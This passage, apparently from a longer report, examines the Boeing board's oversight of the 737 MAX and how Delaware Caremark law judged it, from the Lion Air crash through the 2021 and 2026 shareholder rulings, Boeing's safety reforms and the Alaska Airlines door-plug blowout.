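- five minutes to a four-page legal memo that included "matters related to the Lion Air incident";
- ten minutes to compliance risk, with a report that did not mention the MAX.

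The slides for a closed session also listed the crash as a "Hot Topic". Boeing redacted the whole legal memo before handing it over, so we can't rule out that it contained useful information for directors about MCAS. If it did, they had very little time to discuss it.

### The decision to wait

In his January summary, Muilenburg devoted one paragraph to the crash and said that Boeing was "exploring" software enhancements. In his February summary, he still mentioned the software but not the crash, and he reported that Boeing's shares had recently closed at a record high.

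The directors met again on February 24 and 25, 2019. An addendum to the minutes records that they "decided to delay any investigation until the conclusion of the regulatory investigations", or until they judged an internal one appropriate. There were respectable reasons to wait, since accident investigators have expertise that a board lacks, and a company facing lawsuits may not want to create a second set of findings for the other side to use.

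But airlines were flying the MAX every day, so the board needed to know whether Muilenburg's assurances were right before the investigators finished their work. Indonesia did not publish its final report on the first crash until October 2019, seven months after the second.

Boeing already had some relevant evidence. The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation by January 2019, and in February Boeing gave it text messages from 2016. In them, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 described MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator and wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Muilenburg and the general counsel, Michael Luttig, knew of the messages in early 2019. Zurn does not say that they told the other directors.

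After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Muilenburg wrote to the board much faster. On March 11 he reported that Boeing was reassuring customers and regulators. On March 12, as more countries grounded the MAX, he told directors that those decisions resulted from "public/political pressure, not … any new facts". Edward Liddy, a director, thanked him for his "strong leadership". Meanwhile, Muilenburg had spoken to President Trump and the transportation secretary to try to keep the aircraft flying.

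The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13. According to the complaint, the board did not hold a call about whether Boeing should itself ground the fleet until after that. No minutes or agendas from November 2018 to March 2019 mention a discussion of grounding. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had considered it after the first crash and decided that the crash was an anomaly. The shareholders alleged that this was false.

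The two crashes were 132 days apart. In that time the board held two regular meetings and one optional call.

### Ed Pierson's warnings

Edward Pierson, a retired Navy captain, was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the building. Pierson wrote to the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted and were skipping established procedures to keep up. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended stopping the production line until the factory caught up.

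The House committee's staff traced what happened to that warning and the ones that followed.

| Date | Whom Pierson told | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2018 | Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 programme | Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and schedule after it |
| July 18, 2018 | Campbell, in person | Campbell wrote two days later that he was already taking action, but listed no specific measures |
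| December 19, 2018 | Muilenburg, by letter | A company lawyer contacted Pierson on January 7 and discussed his concerns |
| February 7, 2019 | The same lawyer and Luttig, by email | The staff's account mentions no change as a result |
| February 19, 2019 | Every director, by letter | No reply |
| March 12, 2019 | Every director again | No reply |

At the July meeting Pierson said the military would have stopped work over problems like these. Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation, according to Pierson's testimony to Congress. Pierson took early retirement in August and wrote the later letters as a former employee, after the Lion Air crash made him wonder whether a factory mistake had contributed to it.

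The two main accounts conflict on whether employees' complaints reached the board. Zurn, following the plaintiffs' complaint, states that none did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Pierson wrote to all the directors, and it published the letters. The committee's account is stronger on whether he sent them. It is less clear whether the directors read them, because someone at headquarters could have intercepted them, although nobody has shown that this happened.

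If the February letter reached the board, it did so within days of the meeting at which the directors put off their investigation. Pierson had asked them to look into his concerns and share them with accident investigators, and had offered to answer their questions. He had in effect created his own route to the board, but nobody responded. At Theranos, Tyler Shultz could at least count on being heard, because the director he warned was his grandfather.

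Pierson's warnings were not about MCAS, though. He had no part in designing the aircraft and did not know about the single sensor. The committee's staff found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, so stopping the line in June 2018 might not have prevented either. A reply to Pierson in February 2019 would have helped more indirectly. The directors were then deciding whether to rely on Muilenburg's word, and a reply would have given them a source inside Boeing's operations who did not report to him.

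Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and given him information in return. Pierson denied receiving any. When asked, Muilenburg said Boeing had not slowed production after the 2018 warnings.

### Boeing's defence

Boeing's lawyers argued that the directors had plenty of systems for overseeing risk: the audit committee, the annual risk exercise, internal auditors, ethics hotlines and regular updates from managers and lawyers. They said the board discussed safety regularly, had visited the plants where Boeing built the MAX and, above all, had followed the FAA's long review of the aircraft. On this view, engineers and managers handled safety, the FAA checked their work, and managers told the board when something needed its attention.

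Parts of this are reasonable. Directors can't inspect flight software, and a specialist regulator seems a better judge of an aircraft than a group of retired executives, an admiral and a former ambassador. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, observes that two air disasters make the board's conduct look especially bad. Many boards with equally thin arrangements probably go unnoticed because their companies don't have such disasters.

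But the arrangement had two weak points. The first was that managers alone decided what to pass on. At the 2021 hearing, Zurn asked Boeing's lawyer where the board had told managers to bring it safety problems. The lawyer replied that managers' practice of raising such problems was itself the protocol, but could not point to anything in writing. The lawyer also conceded that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the board on MCAS before the first crash, so the practice, if it existed, had failed to bring the board the most important problem.

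The other weak point was the FAA, which depended heavily on Boeing for information. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. According to the House committee's staff, 39% of respondents to a November 2016 company survey said they had felt undue pressure. The shareholders alleged that Boeing never updated its 2014 safety assessment after making MCAS easier to trigger, and that the FAA, not knowing this, removed all mention of the software from its 2017 report on pilot training. Directors who relied on the FAA's approval were therefore largely relying on Boeing's managers again.

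## The Delaware ruling against Boeing's directors

On September 7, 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to continue suing Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. Boeing's defence was that managers told the board what it needed to know, which would probably have been a good defence in the 1960s.

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether the directors of Allis-Chalmers, an equipment maker, were liable for price fixing by its employees. It held that directors could trust their employees until something made them suspicious, and had no duty before then to run "a corporate system of espionage". But a board with no reporting system seldom hears anything that would make it suspicious.

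### Caremark and the duty to try to find out

The modern duty of oversight is usually called the Caremark duty, after a health-care company with about 7,000 employees. Caremark paid doctors for research and advice, and some prescribed its products to patients on government insurance. Federal law forbids paying for such referrals. In 1994 a grand jury charged that more than $1.1 million had gone to one Minneapolis doctor to get him to distribute a growth hormone. The company pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued to recover the money from the directors.

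The two sides settled, so the judge, William Allen, only had to decide whether the settlement was fair. To do that, he had to estimate how strong the claim was, which depended on what directors are obliged to do. He concluded that directors can't supervise a company without information, so they must try in good faith to make sure it has a reporting system they consider adequate. He left the design of the system to them.

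By that standard, Caremark's directors had done reasonably well. They had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and a confidential hotline. The outside auditors had found no material weakness in the company's controls. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, saw a "very low probability" that the directors had breached any duty. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

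### Stone v. Ritter and bad faith

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Shareholders of AmSouth, a bank, sued fifteen current and former directors after it paid some $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged violations of the federal law against money laundering (Richards, Layton & Finger, *The AmSouth Litigation*, 2006). The shareholders lost because the bank had a compliance department that reported to the board, even though employees had failed to file the reports on suspicious customers that the law required.

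The court set out two ways in which directors can breach the duty.

- **No system.** The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- **Ignored warnings.** The directors had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", which kept them from learning of problems that needed their attention. Shareholders usually try to prove this by pointing to a red flag that the directors saw and did nothing about.

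In both cases the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. If a kettle company's directors set up a safety committee but read its papers too quickly and miss a fault that starts fires, they have been careless but are not in breach. They are in breach if they hear about the fires and choose not to find out more, because they have then acted in bad faith.

The distinction matters because Delaware lets a company write into its charter that directors will not owe damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A charter can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith. As Gibson Dunn (2006) explains, the court in *Stone* treated a failure to act in good faith as a breach of the duty of loyalty. Directors can therefore be liable for failed oversight whatever the charter contains, but only if shareholders prove something much worse than negligence. Cleary Gottlieb summarized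 the practical effect for clients in the title *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006).

A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to bring it. Shareholders who want to sue without first asking the board must also show that asking would be futile, typically because at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must support this with specific facts before they can question witnesses or demand documents through ordinary discovery. Delaware does let shareholders with a proper purpose inspect some company records before they sue, and most serious oversight suits now start with such an inspection.

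### Blue Bell's listeria

For years after *Stone*, hardly any shareholders successfully pleaded that a board had no reporting system. A shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made little besides ice cream, later succeeded.

In early 2015 Blue Bell had an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can survive in cold, damp factories. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) notes that three people died. VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students, states that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. According to the shareholder who sued, the minutes of that year's board meetings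 mention none of them.

The lower court dismissed the suit because the board had received reports about the company's operations from managers and outsiders, JD Supra explains. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the opinion, looked for signs that the directors had tried to monitor food safety specifically. On the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no protocol requiring managers to bring it up. Managers had passed on some good news about sanitation but withheld the bad news. The board regularly discussed operations, but practically every board does, and if that were enough, shareholders could almost never win such a suit.

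Blue Bell's directors also pointed out that the company had complied with food regulations, since it had written sanitation procedures and government inspectors visited its plants. Strine accepted that Blue Bell had "nominally complied" but didn't think this helped the directors. The regulations covered how managers ran a factory, and a company could follow them while its board heard nothing about whether the ice cream was safe. Compliance was therefore no evidence that the *board* had made an effort. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) concluded that a board which delegates compliance entirely to management may have failed in its duty.

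Strine called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell. The phrase has come to mean a risk so central to the business that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. It is easier to apply to a company with a single food product than it would be to a conglomerate with forty products.

In a separate part of the case, the court also considered whether friendship kept the directors from fairly deciding on a suit against the chief executive, Paul Kruse. It doubted that one director, W.J. Rankin, could be impartial, because he had spent a career at Blue Bell under the Kruse family, which had also helped get a college building named after him.

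Strine ruled only that the suit could continue, not that anyone had broken the law. The directors settled it in 2020 for $60 million. But lower courts followed his reasoning. In October 2019, a Chancery judge let shareholders sue the directors of Clovis Oncology, a small drug company with one promising cancer treatment, for allegedly ignoring signs that managers were overstating its trial results.

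### What Zurn decided about Boeing

Boeing was the next big test, and Zurn held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach.

Zurn followed Strine's reasoning closely on the board's lack of a system for monitoring safety. Aircraft safety was obviously mission-critical for Boeing, as food safety was for the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Yet Boeing's board, like Blue Bell's, had no committee, regular agenda time or reporting rule for safety. The audit committee's general responsibility for risk did not make up for this, and neither did the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, for much the same reason that food inspections had not excused Blue Bell's directors.

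The question at this stage was whether the directors had tried to set up any system for monitoring safety. The shareholders did not have to show that a better system would have caught the problem with MCAS. That would have been hard to show, because Boeing's own engineers had rated the problem as a very small risk.

Under *Stone*, the shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. Nobody had found an email in which a director admitted this, so Zurn inferred it, partly from David Calhoun's claim to newspapers that the board had considered grounding the aircraft. The shareholders alleged that this claim was false. If so, it suggested that he knew what the board should have been doing.

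This is probably the weakest step in the ruling. One director's account after two disasters is weak evidence of what he thought before them, and even weaker evidence of what his colleagues thought. The directors evidently agreed. In *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* they stressed that Zurn had ruled on a "partial record", and expressed confidence in the full one, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's account.

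Gaps in the minutes and agendas also counted against the directors. The Court of Chancery had explained why in an earlier ruling, in a 2020 case about the vehicle maker Kandi Technologies. If an event would be expected to leave a document and the company doesn't produce one, shareholders are entitled to the inference that the event didn't happen. The company holds the records and has every reason to hand over any that make its directors look good. At a trial, the directors could have filled the gaps by testifying about what they said to each other.

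The other kind of breach, ignoring a warning, was more straightforward. The Lion Air crash was the red flag, and the directors certainly knew about it. Boeing's lawyers argued that the board had responded with its calls, updates and meetings. Zurn saw a board that accepted Muilenburg's assurances and treated the crash largely as a problem of publicity and production. The decision in February 2019 to put off an investigation hurt the directors here, since it looked like a deliberate choice not to find out. (A board that had simply forgotten to investigate might have had a better defence.)

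Zurn dismissed two other sets of claims. One was against Boeing's officers, but the shareholders had not shown why the board couldn't decide for itself whether to pursue them. The other challenged the directors' decision to let Muilenburg retire with share awards that he would have lost if they had fired him for cause, but a board can have legitimate reasons to want a quiet departure.

The court therefore dismissed the claims against the officers, some of whom knew about the software, but let the case proceed against the outside directors, who apparently did not know about it before the first crash. This follows from the procedure, though it looks backwards as a matter of blame. A board that can't decide impartially whether to sue its own members may still be able to decide whether to sue its officers.

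The court made this ruling on a motion to dismiss. The parties settled within about two months, so no court tried the allegations or decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

### Officers who keep bad news to themselves

Boeing's directors could complain that nobody had told them about the problems. In January 2023 Travis Laster, another Chancery judge, ruled that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious problems upward.

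The case concerned David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that he had tolerated widespread sexual harassment, ignored repeated complaints and harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight. Laster disagreed, reasoning that directors depend on officers for nearly everything they know, and that a board can't oversee a company if the people who see problems are free not to report them. Officers must therefore make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas, and must address red flags or report them upward.

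The duty has limits. A finance chief who hears about a problem in a factory usually has no duty under this rule to report it, unless the problem is glaring. An officer breaches the duty only by acting in bad faith, which is as hard to prove against officers as it is against directors. The duty also applies only to officers, so it would not have covered Ed Pierson at the Renton factory or Erika Cheung in the Theranos laboratory, though it might have covered the executives who received their warnings.

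McDonald's shareholders gained little from the ruling. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the complaints by revising policies and eventually firing Fairhurst. With those claims dismissed, the board could decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so Laster dismissed the claim against him too. Most suits against officers are likely to face the same obstacle. If the directors behaved decently, they decide whether to sue, and they may well conclude that suing a former colleague isn't worth the trouble.

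### Suits that failed

Even after *Marchand* and Boeing, a dangerous product and an inattentive board are not always enough for a shareholder suit to succeed. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, sued its directors and lost.

In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had put malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software that as many as 18,000 customers installed. Cybersecurity was central to the company's business. The board had assigned it to two committees, but one had received only a single briefing on the subject, and neither had reported on it to the full board in the roughly two years before the attack was discovered. The company had also allegedly used the password "solarwinds123".

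Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit against SolarWinds's directors in September 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2023. Glasscock thought the reporting was poor, but he did not find an "utter failure" to have a system, because a committee had met once about cybersecurity. Another obstacle to the suit was that SolarWinds had not broken any law by being hacked. Glasscock noted that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which they would be.

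An earlier suit, against General Motors' directors over a fatal defect, had also failed, in 2015. In August 2026, the same judge who had ruled against Boeing's directors dismissed the whole of a later suit against them, brought after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

By then Boeing's board had a safety committee and discussed safety at every meeting, so the shareholders couldn't argue that it had no system for overseeing safety. Instead, they spent ninety-five pages of their complaint on reports that the board and its committees had received over three years, and treated nearly all of them as red flags. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is".

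Zurn largely agreed. A red flag has to be bright enough to tell directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and it has to concern something similar to what later went wrong. Most of the reports failed one of those tests:

- Some described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, or parts from a supplier that needed repair.
- Some concerned unrelated problems. Debris left inside aircraft is dangerous, but the shareholders had not alleged that it played any part in the accident.
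- Some were too vague. Reports in 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent letters of investigation, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about.

The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production schedules that Boeing couldn't meet safely and legally. They compared Boeing to Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly broken mine-safety laws on purpose. Zurn found no such intent at Boeing, where managers had repeatedly delayed planned increases in production.

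Both SolarWinds and the second Boeing case distinguish business risk from legal risk. Zurn quotes a 2023 ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." The distinction exists because judges are bad at deciding in hindsight whether a gamble was sensible, whereas no director may knowingly let a company break the law. But it fits safety poorly, because a product's danger does not depend on whether anyone has regulated it yet, and a board can be just as negligent about an unregulated danger.

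Courts still allow some suits to proceed. In September 2025 Laster allowed one against directors and officers of the bank Regions Financial, who had allegedly learned that some of its overdraft fees were illegal and kept charging them. Two months earlier, a suit over an allegedly illegal scheme at the drug company Corcept had failed because, in Zurn's summary, the complaint did not identify red flags that should have alerted the directors.

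Even fewer cases reach a verdict. In July 2025 a trial began over whether Meta's directors had let the company violate a federal order on users' privacy, but the parties settled on the second day. Delaware judges have therefore written very little about what a proven breach looks like, though they have written a great deal about what shareholders must allege.

### Narrower access to company records

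The shareholders in the first Boeing case had obtained emails between Muilenburg and the directors, as well as minutes and slides. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to obtain such emails, after companies and their lawyers complained that requests to inspect records were turning into full-scale document searches before anyone had sued.

The amended law mostly limits shareholders to formal papers. These include the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials directors received in connection with a decision, recent annual financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

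If the company has no minutes or similar records, a judge can order it to produce whatever serves the same function. Otherwise, shareholders who want additional documents must show a compelling need for specific ones and provide clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

Under these rules, the first Boeing suit's claim that the board had no system for aircraft safety would probably have survived, since it rested mostly on committee charters, agendas and minutes. The claim about ignored warnings would have been harder to plead because it drew on emails, including one in which Muilenburg described the November briefing as "optional" and one in which Kenneth Duberstein complained about terrible press. Nobody kept minutes of the briefing, so a judge might have ordered emails as a substitute, but the shareholders would first have had to find out that it took place.

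The second Boeing suit did not test the new rules, which apply only to requests made after February 17, 2025. By that date, the shareholders had already used Boeing's records to draft their complaint.

### The paperwork objection

Law firms drew advice for their clients from the 2021 ruling. Radin and Glasser (2021), in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, wrote that boards needed to oversee mission-critical safety and also to have "documentation demonstrating this oversight". This is sound advice for a client, but it invites the objection that directors can satisfy the law with paperwork. They could form a committee, put safety on the agenda and record a short discussion, and if the product later hurt someone, the minutes would protect them even if they had learned nothing.

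The second Boeing ruling gives this objection some force. One problem covered in the reports was that workers were sometimes incorrectly "stamping" manufacturing steps, which means certifying that they had completed them. The 2023 compliance report conceded that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But it also described root-cause analysis, more training and better communication, so Zurn treated the problem as a risk that managers were addressing, not as a call for the board to act. Managers write these reports, and few will report a problem without adding that they have a plan.

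The FAA's letters are more troubling. The shareholders believed that some of the letters concerned Boeing's rules for recording the removal of parts. Workers had kept no record of removing the bolts that should have held the panel in place. A director who asked what the letters were about would have been better informed, but a lawsuit against that director would also have been slightly easier to bring.

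Zurn's reply to part of this is that if every report of a problem could become evidence of disloyalty, the boards that asked for the most information would run the greatest legal risk, and sensible lawyers would advise directors to ask for less. Written records also have uses besides protecting directors. Had Blue Bell's board put food safety on its agenda every quarter, a manager reporting to it in the year of the ten listeria results would have had to either mention them or decide to hide them, and most people find it harder to write something false than to say nothing when nobody has asked.

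That reply is persuasive for a board with no system, but much less so for one that already has a committee and a thick folder. The law offers a good remedy when a fault at a kettle company has no route to the board, and occasionally offers one when directors read about the fires and do nothing. It offers almost none when a technician uses the wrong code or a manager turns "fires" into "overheating events". In those cases the directors don't know anything is wrong, and under *Stone* they are liable only if they knew they were failing to do their job.

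## What Boeing changed, and what happened next

Boeing began reforms well before the 2021 ruling. A month after the second crash, its directors set up a temporary committee to review how the company designed aircraft. Over the next three years, Boeing added nearly everything that shareholders accused the board of lacking. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, because someone at the Renton factory had closed it without its bolts.

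### The new channels

The temporary committee made its recommendations in August 2019, and the board adopted them. Most of the dates below come from the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a February 2024 report by an expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety management at Congress's request.

| Date | Change | How it was meant to move information |
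|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Aerospace Safety Committee, a permanent committee of the board | Directors have a regular place to hear about the safety of design, production and maintenance |
| 2019 | All engineers report up to the chief engineer | Engineers' concerns rise through other engineers |
| 2019 | Product safety organisation, whose head reports to the chief engineer and to the board's committee | Directors hear about safety from somebody other than the chief executive |
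| 2019 | Speak Up, an online portal | Employees report concerns about products, quality or ethics in confidence |
| 2019 | Separate chair and chief executive | The chief executive no longer leads the board that oversees him |
| June 2021 | Safety management system begins operating | Staff report hazards, and managers assess the risks and check that fixes work |
| 2021 | Chief aerospace safety officer | One executive is responsible for safety across the company |
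| 2022 | Ombudsperson | Employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf can take problems to a neutral party |
| 2022 | First annual report from the safety officer | The public can read what Boeing says it is doing |

Boeing's changes addressed much of what had gone wrong before the crashes. The safety committee gave Boeing the kind of board-level reporting system it had lacked, and the head of product safety could report directly to the committee.

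The ombudsperson was in a weaker position, reporting to the chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Boeing also chose a new leader who was already on the board. David Calhoun, the lead director who in November 2018 had advised Muilenburg to contact the board, became chair in 2019 and chief executive in January 2020.

The board also tied executives' pay loosely to safety. The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual bonus for 2022.

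### The settlement

In November 2021 the directors agreed to settle the shareholders' suit for $237.5 million, one of the largest derivative settlements on record, according to ISS Governance. The directors' insurers paid all of it. The Columbian explained that the money went to Boeing, less the lawyers' fees. People familiar with the talks didn't expect the directors to admit wrongdoing, according to Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit*.

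Boeing also accepted several conditions:

- It would run the ombudsperson programme for five years.
- Within a year it would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and it would keep at least three such directors on the board.
- It would write the separation of chair and chief executive into its bylaws, and the chair would have to be an independent director.

The last condition mostly made permanent what the board had already done. The expertise requirement went further, since Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* described a lack of expertise as a shortcoming of the board that oversaw the MAX's certification.

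Accounts differ on whom the ombudsperson was for. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, describes a channel for Boeing employees generally. The Columbian and the expert panel describe one for employees doing work on the FAA's behalf. A mechanic at Renton could easily have assumed the ombudsperson was for someone else.

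### What employees told the expert panel

The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, mostly before the Portland accident. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. They spoke to people at every level of Boeing, including line workers and one board member.

The FAA panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed the international and American frameworks for safety management, but many employees knew little about them. It described "a disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture. Employees across the company doubted that the safety programme would last.

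The panel found that employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and often didn't know which of several reporting systems to use. Those who filed a report weren't always told the outcome. Most employees preferred to tell their own manager, but managers didn't consistently enter these concerns into the safety system, and the panel couldn't verify that anyone tracked or resolved them. A board committee relying on the system's figures could therefore have received accurate totals that left out much of what workers were telling their managers.

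Some employees also feared retaliation. A manager who set people's pay and decided on discipline could also investigate safety reports, including those from the manager's own chain of command. Boeing had given the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA more independence from the managers whose designs they judged. The panel thought this had helped, but it also thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine whom Boeing furloughs first. Some of these employees said their bosses had treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they complained of interference.

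Boeing had little data with which to answer these criticisms. It tracked how many people had completed its safety training but not whether they had learned anything, and when the panel asked for data on whether its reforms of the certification work were effective, Boeing provided none.

Interviews can overrepresent people with grievances, and the panel published few figures on how common each complaint was. But some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to exaggerate.

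### Four missing bolts

The panel that came off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. It separated at about 14,800 feet, six minutes after take-off. Eight people had minor injuries, and the two seats nearest the hole were empty. The aircraft was about three months old.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the events at the factory. They began with five damaged rivets beside the plug, according to its report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

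- **September 1, 2023.** Boeing staff asked Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier of the fuselage, to repair the rivets.
- **September 6.** A Spirit contractor certified that the rivets had been replaced. A Boeing inspector found that someone had only painted over them.
- **September 17.** With the repair still undone, staff raised the delay to the third tier of factory management. A note in the tracking system warned that anyone removing a part had to write a removal record first.
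- **September 18.** Somebody opened the plug, which meant taking out its four bolts. Nobody wrote the record. The one worker on the door team with real experience of plugs was on leave.
- **September 19.** Somebody closed the plug during the evening shift, when no door specialists were on duty. In a photograph that workers texted to each other at about 6:39 p.m., three of the four bolts are visibly missing. The fourth position is out of view.
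- **September 20.** An inspector signed off the repair after checking the paperwork for the rivets. Her task didn't involve looking at the aircraft, and wall panels already covered the plug.

The removal record would have triggered an inspection of the plug. Without it, the inspector could not tell from the paperwork that anyone had touched the bolts. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

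Escalation worked quite well for the rivet problem. It was holding up production, so staff reported it up three levels of management in under three weeks. The missing bolts caused no delay, and the workers who texted the photograph were discussing how to put the cabin interior back.

### Ten years of trouble with one instruction

The instruction on when to write a removal record was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than rules. The NTSB found that Boeing had known for at least a decade that workers had trouble following it.

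Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction through the new portal between January 2019 and April 2024, though some may have come after the accident. Internal auditors repeatedly found unauthorised removals. From 2018 to 2023 the instruction also came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing had disclosed itself. One of those disclosures involved a wing panel that came off in flight.

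Boeing responded each time, revising the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023 and sending staff 12 alerts about it from 2020. The FAA accepted the corrective actions, but the problem continued. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals, which was still under way when the Alaska aircraft left the factory.

Before the crashes, managers had kept safety warnings from the board. This time the warnings reached senior leaders, who ordered fixes but apparently never established that the fixes worked. It is unclear whether the board's safety committee knew about the removals, and Zurn dismissed the shareholder suit over the accident without settling that question.

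Boeing lost many experienced people during the grounding and the pandemic, then hired quickly from 2022. A Boeing executive told investigators that the share of the 737 workforce with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25% and 30%. Boeing did not assess how this would affect quality.

The safety management system might have prompted such an assessment, but Boeing did not expect to extend it fully to the production line until 2025. The NTSB asked 15 workers and managers on the line about the system, and none could explain what it was. Most took "safety culture" to mean avoiding injuries at work, which was roughly its meaning in the board's slides before the crashes.

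Most of the workers who spoke to the NTSB, however, said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and none said anyone had pressed them to do work beyond their abilities. The agency considered the sample too small to judge the factory's culture. It had planned a wider survey for October 2024 but gave it up after a seven-week strike.

The FAA missed the pattern as well. In the year to September 2023 its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton but cited the removal instruction in none of them. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the failings "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA", according to the agency's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

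### New leaders and closer supervision

In March 2024 Calhoun announced that he would leave by the end of the year. The head of the commercial aircraft division left immediately, and the board's chair, Larry Kellner, did not stand for re-election. Steve Mollenkopf, a former chief executive of the chip maker Qualcomm, replaced him. Kelly Ortberg, who had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, became chief executive that August. Homendy later credited Ortberg with safety improvements (Funk, 2025, *NTSB Chair says systemic failures led to door plug flying off*).

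On the production line, Boeing no longer lets an aircraft move to the next station with important work unfinished unless managers have assessed the risk and planned for it. New members of the door team must perform each task ten times under supervision. By June 2024 Boeing had revised the removal instruction again and allowed only people with extra training to write removal records. A year later, the NTSB was still recommending that Boeing make the instruction clear and concise.

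After the accident, the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories. It accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and began tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the agency was still meeting Boeing every week in June 2025.

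The federal criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. The door plug blew out two days before that period ended, and in May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then reached a settlement that required Boeing to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, the same sum as in the rejected deal, according to Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing*. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

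By then the FAA had begun to relax its limit on production. In May 2026 it approved 47 aircraft a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*), although slow wing production has made that rate hard to sustain. Boeing is aiming for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). It is also opening another 737 assembly line, which in November 2026 still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

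### Too far from the factory, or too soon to tell?

One reading of this history is that boardroom reforms don't reach the factory floor. Boeing's board had created a safety committee four years before the Alaska aircraft was assembled in Renton. The company also had a reporting portal, a safety officer and a published safety report, yet people on the assembly line couldn't describe the system they were supposed to be part of.

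The other reading is that Boeing needed more time, and that the accident happened while its reforms were still under way. The safety management system had been running for just over two years and had not fully reached the production line, and the company was rebuilding its workforce after the pandemic. The expert panel quoted the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that a safety culture "emerges gradually".

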